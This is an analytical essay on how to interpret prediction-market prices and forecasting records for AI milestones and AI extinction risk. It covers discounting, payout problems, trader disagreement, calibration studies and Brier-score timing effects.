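The last row matters for Manifold's AI markets. *A tool to find your underperforming Manifold positions and free up capital* (2026), a post by a Manifold user, advises traders to sell any position that would return less than the margin rate even if they won. A NO contract bought at 80 cents with four years left returns at best 5.7% a year, so this advice would lead the traders who hold down the price of an unlikely milestone to sell.

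Polymarket traders will also be able to borrow from an outside lender, according to The Block's *Gondor v1 to let users borrow against their entire Polymarket portfolio*. Borrowing helps correct prices only if it costs less than the trader could earn elsewhere.

### When winners cannot use the payout

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so a YES contract is worth nothing to someone who plans to hold it until it resolves, however likely they think extinction is.

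The NO side doesn't reveal traders' beliefs either. Compare a NO contract, which costs 1 − p, with putting the same money in a savings account. If humanity survives, the contract becomes $1 and the account becomes (1 − p)(1 + r)^T. If it doesn't, both are worthless. The contract is therefore the better choice whenever

p > 1 − D

The calculation no longer depends on the chance of extinction. With four years left and a 5% annual return elsewhere, any price up to 17.7% could persist whether traders put the risk at 1% or 50%. For a deadline of 2100, the limit is about 97%. Someone who expects extinction might also prefer to spend the money now, which makes them even less likely to buy NO.

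Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold markets of this kind, including one on how AI would kill everyone if it did. A commenter warned that many of them work as "mana-weighted polls", because traders can't benefit when their contracts resolve YES. This description fits the market on how AI would kill everyone especially well, since it could pay out only after everyone was dead. People trade in it to express an opinion, and those with more mana can move the price further.

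It fits less well where NO can pay out or where traders expect to sell early. Yudkowsky's Manifold market on extinction before 2030 is due to end in a refund in 2027. Traders can profit by selling at a better price before then, so they are betting on how other people's opinions will move. Writers can get a more informative price from a market on a warning sign that people would survive to see. Kendiukhov's list includes one on whether there will be an international moratorium on advanced AI development by the end of 2033.

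AGI could cause a milder version of the same problem by changing what money is worth. Suppose a dollar would be w times as useful to traders if the milestone happens as it would be otherwise. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the fair price then satisfies

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

If traders put AGI at 50% but expect money to matter half as much afterward, YES is worth 33 cents. Traders who fear losing their jobs to AGI might value the payout more than usual, which would push the price above 50 cents. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

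### What a price means when traders disagree

Unlike the traders described so far, who share one belief, traders in real AI markets disagree widely, partly because they define AGI differently. Economists dispute what the price represents when traders disagree, and Maresca summarizes the debate.

Charles Manski considered traders who care only about expected profit and stake everything they have. Suppose their budgets are equal and the price is 60 cents. Everyone who puts the chance above 60% buys YES, and everyone else buys NO. For each YES contract there must be one NO contract, so YES buyers must supply 60% of the money. The price therefore shows that 60% of traders believe the chance is above 60%, and little else. Those 60% might all believe 61% or all believe 100%, and the others might believe anything from zero to 60%. In general the average belief can lie anywhere between

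p² and 2p − p²

which is 36% to 84% at a price of 60 cents.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that prices are much more informative if traders avoid risking too much. Under log utility, a common model of caution, traders bet more the more they disagree with the price, and the price equals the average belief weighted by budget. Suppose one trader has $4,000 and believes the probability is 80%, while four others have $1,000 each and believe it is 20%. The price settles at 50%, although the unweighted average of the five beliefs is 32%.

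Wolfers and Zitzewitz's assumptions are closer to how careful people bet, since few stake everything on one contract. But even under those assumptions, a price held for months may show only that the same wealthy trader hasn't changed their mind. Page and Clemen also showed that having to wait for a payout keeps out people whose beliefs are near the price, so the traders who disagree with the price most are left to set it.

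### How accurate AI forecasts have been

By 2022 Metaculus had resolved 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the community prediction implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. The Brier score was 0.203, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. In some cases nobody had tried the task, or a team had met the technical requirement but not submitted the result to a journal, as the question required. Forecasters did worse on questions with numerical answers, where only 2 of 16 outcomes fell inside the range that should have contained half of them.

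That record is small and old, and most of the yes-or-no questions lasted less than three months. Metaculus later defended its score of 0.207 on a larger set of 64 questions. In a simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts (where events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time) scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to confirm it.

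More recently, forecasters made the opposite mistake. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI and other risks. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four measures, while experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

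The 421 respondents to one survey did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
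| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's median benchmark forecasts were close to the outcomes, but that doesn't test whether its probabilities are reliable. Only three resolved questions could test that, all on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three events happened, for a Brier score of 0.26. Most respondents expected rapid AI progress, so another group might have done worse.

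Accuracy seems to depend on who is forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, in which Metaculus users and a machine-learning researcher, Jacob Steinhardt, were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. Forecasters expected too much progress in the early Metaculus questions and too little in 2022, so a reader can't apply a fixed correction to an AI price.

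Accuracy on short-term questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy on distant ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it gave no basis for deciding whose views to trust.

Better forecasters won't necessarily correct long-dated prices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the best AI forecasting systems were roughly level with the best people by mid-2026. It also reports that one company's founder said its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Anyone with such a system has a very high r, at least while easy profits last, and so little reason to lock up money until 2030 to correct a price by ten points.

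### How the reading date changes the score

A forecast usually improves as the answer becomes obvious, so its score depends on when someone reads it. For example, if a one-year market stands at 30% for nine months, jumps to 95% for the last three and resolves YES, a reading from the last three months scores better than one from the first nine.

| Reading | Figure scored | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
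| A quarter of the way through | 30% | 0.490 |
| Just before resolution | 95% | 0.003 |
| Every moment, then average the scores | 30%, then 95% | 0.368 |
| Time-weighted average price | 46.25% | 0.289 |

Metaculus used the third method for its score of 0.207, weighting each score by how long the forecast stood. Averaging the prices first, as a TWAP does, never gives a worse score than averaging the scores, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and large errors count for less. A TWAP's record is therefore not directly comparable with a forecasting site's.

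The choice makes a large difference on real questions. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* found a score of 0.092 across all subjects when Metaculus's site read forecasts at resolution. Averaged over each question's whole life, the score was 0.126. On AI questions in 2023, the community prediction scored 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier, slightly worse than always answering 50%. (Only 13 questions had forecasts a year ahead, compared with 46 at resolution, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.)

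Market prices also change meaning with time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* fits the formula

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price

to trades on Kalshi. If a is zero, a b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. The average b rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. At 1.32, a price of 20% corresponds to a chance of about 14%, and a price of 70% to about 75%. However, b at that distance ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports, and none of the study's six categories was AI. It would be a mistake to apply the average to an AGI contract as if it were a known correction.

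*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that sports prices behaved like probabilities in the middle of a contract's life but not in its final minutes, so a later reading isn't always better. The fairest test of a price four years before its deadline would be how accurate similar prices were four years before their own deadlines. There is hardly any such record for AI. In March 2023, Metaculus had only eight resolved questions, on any subject, with forecasts that could be scored five years ahead.
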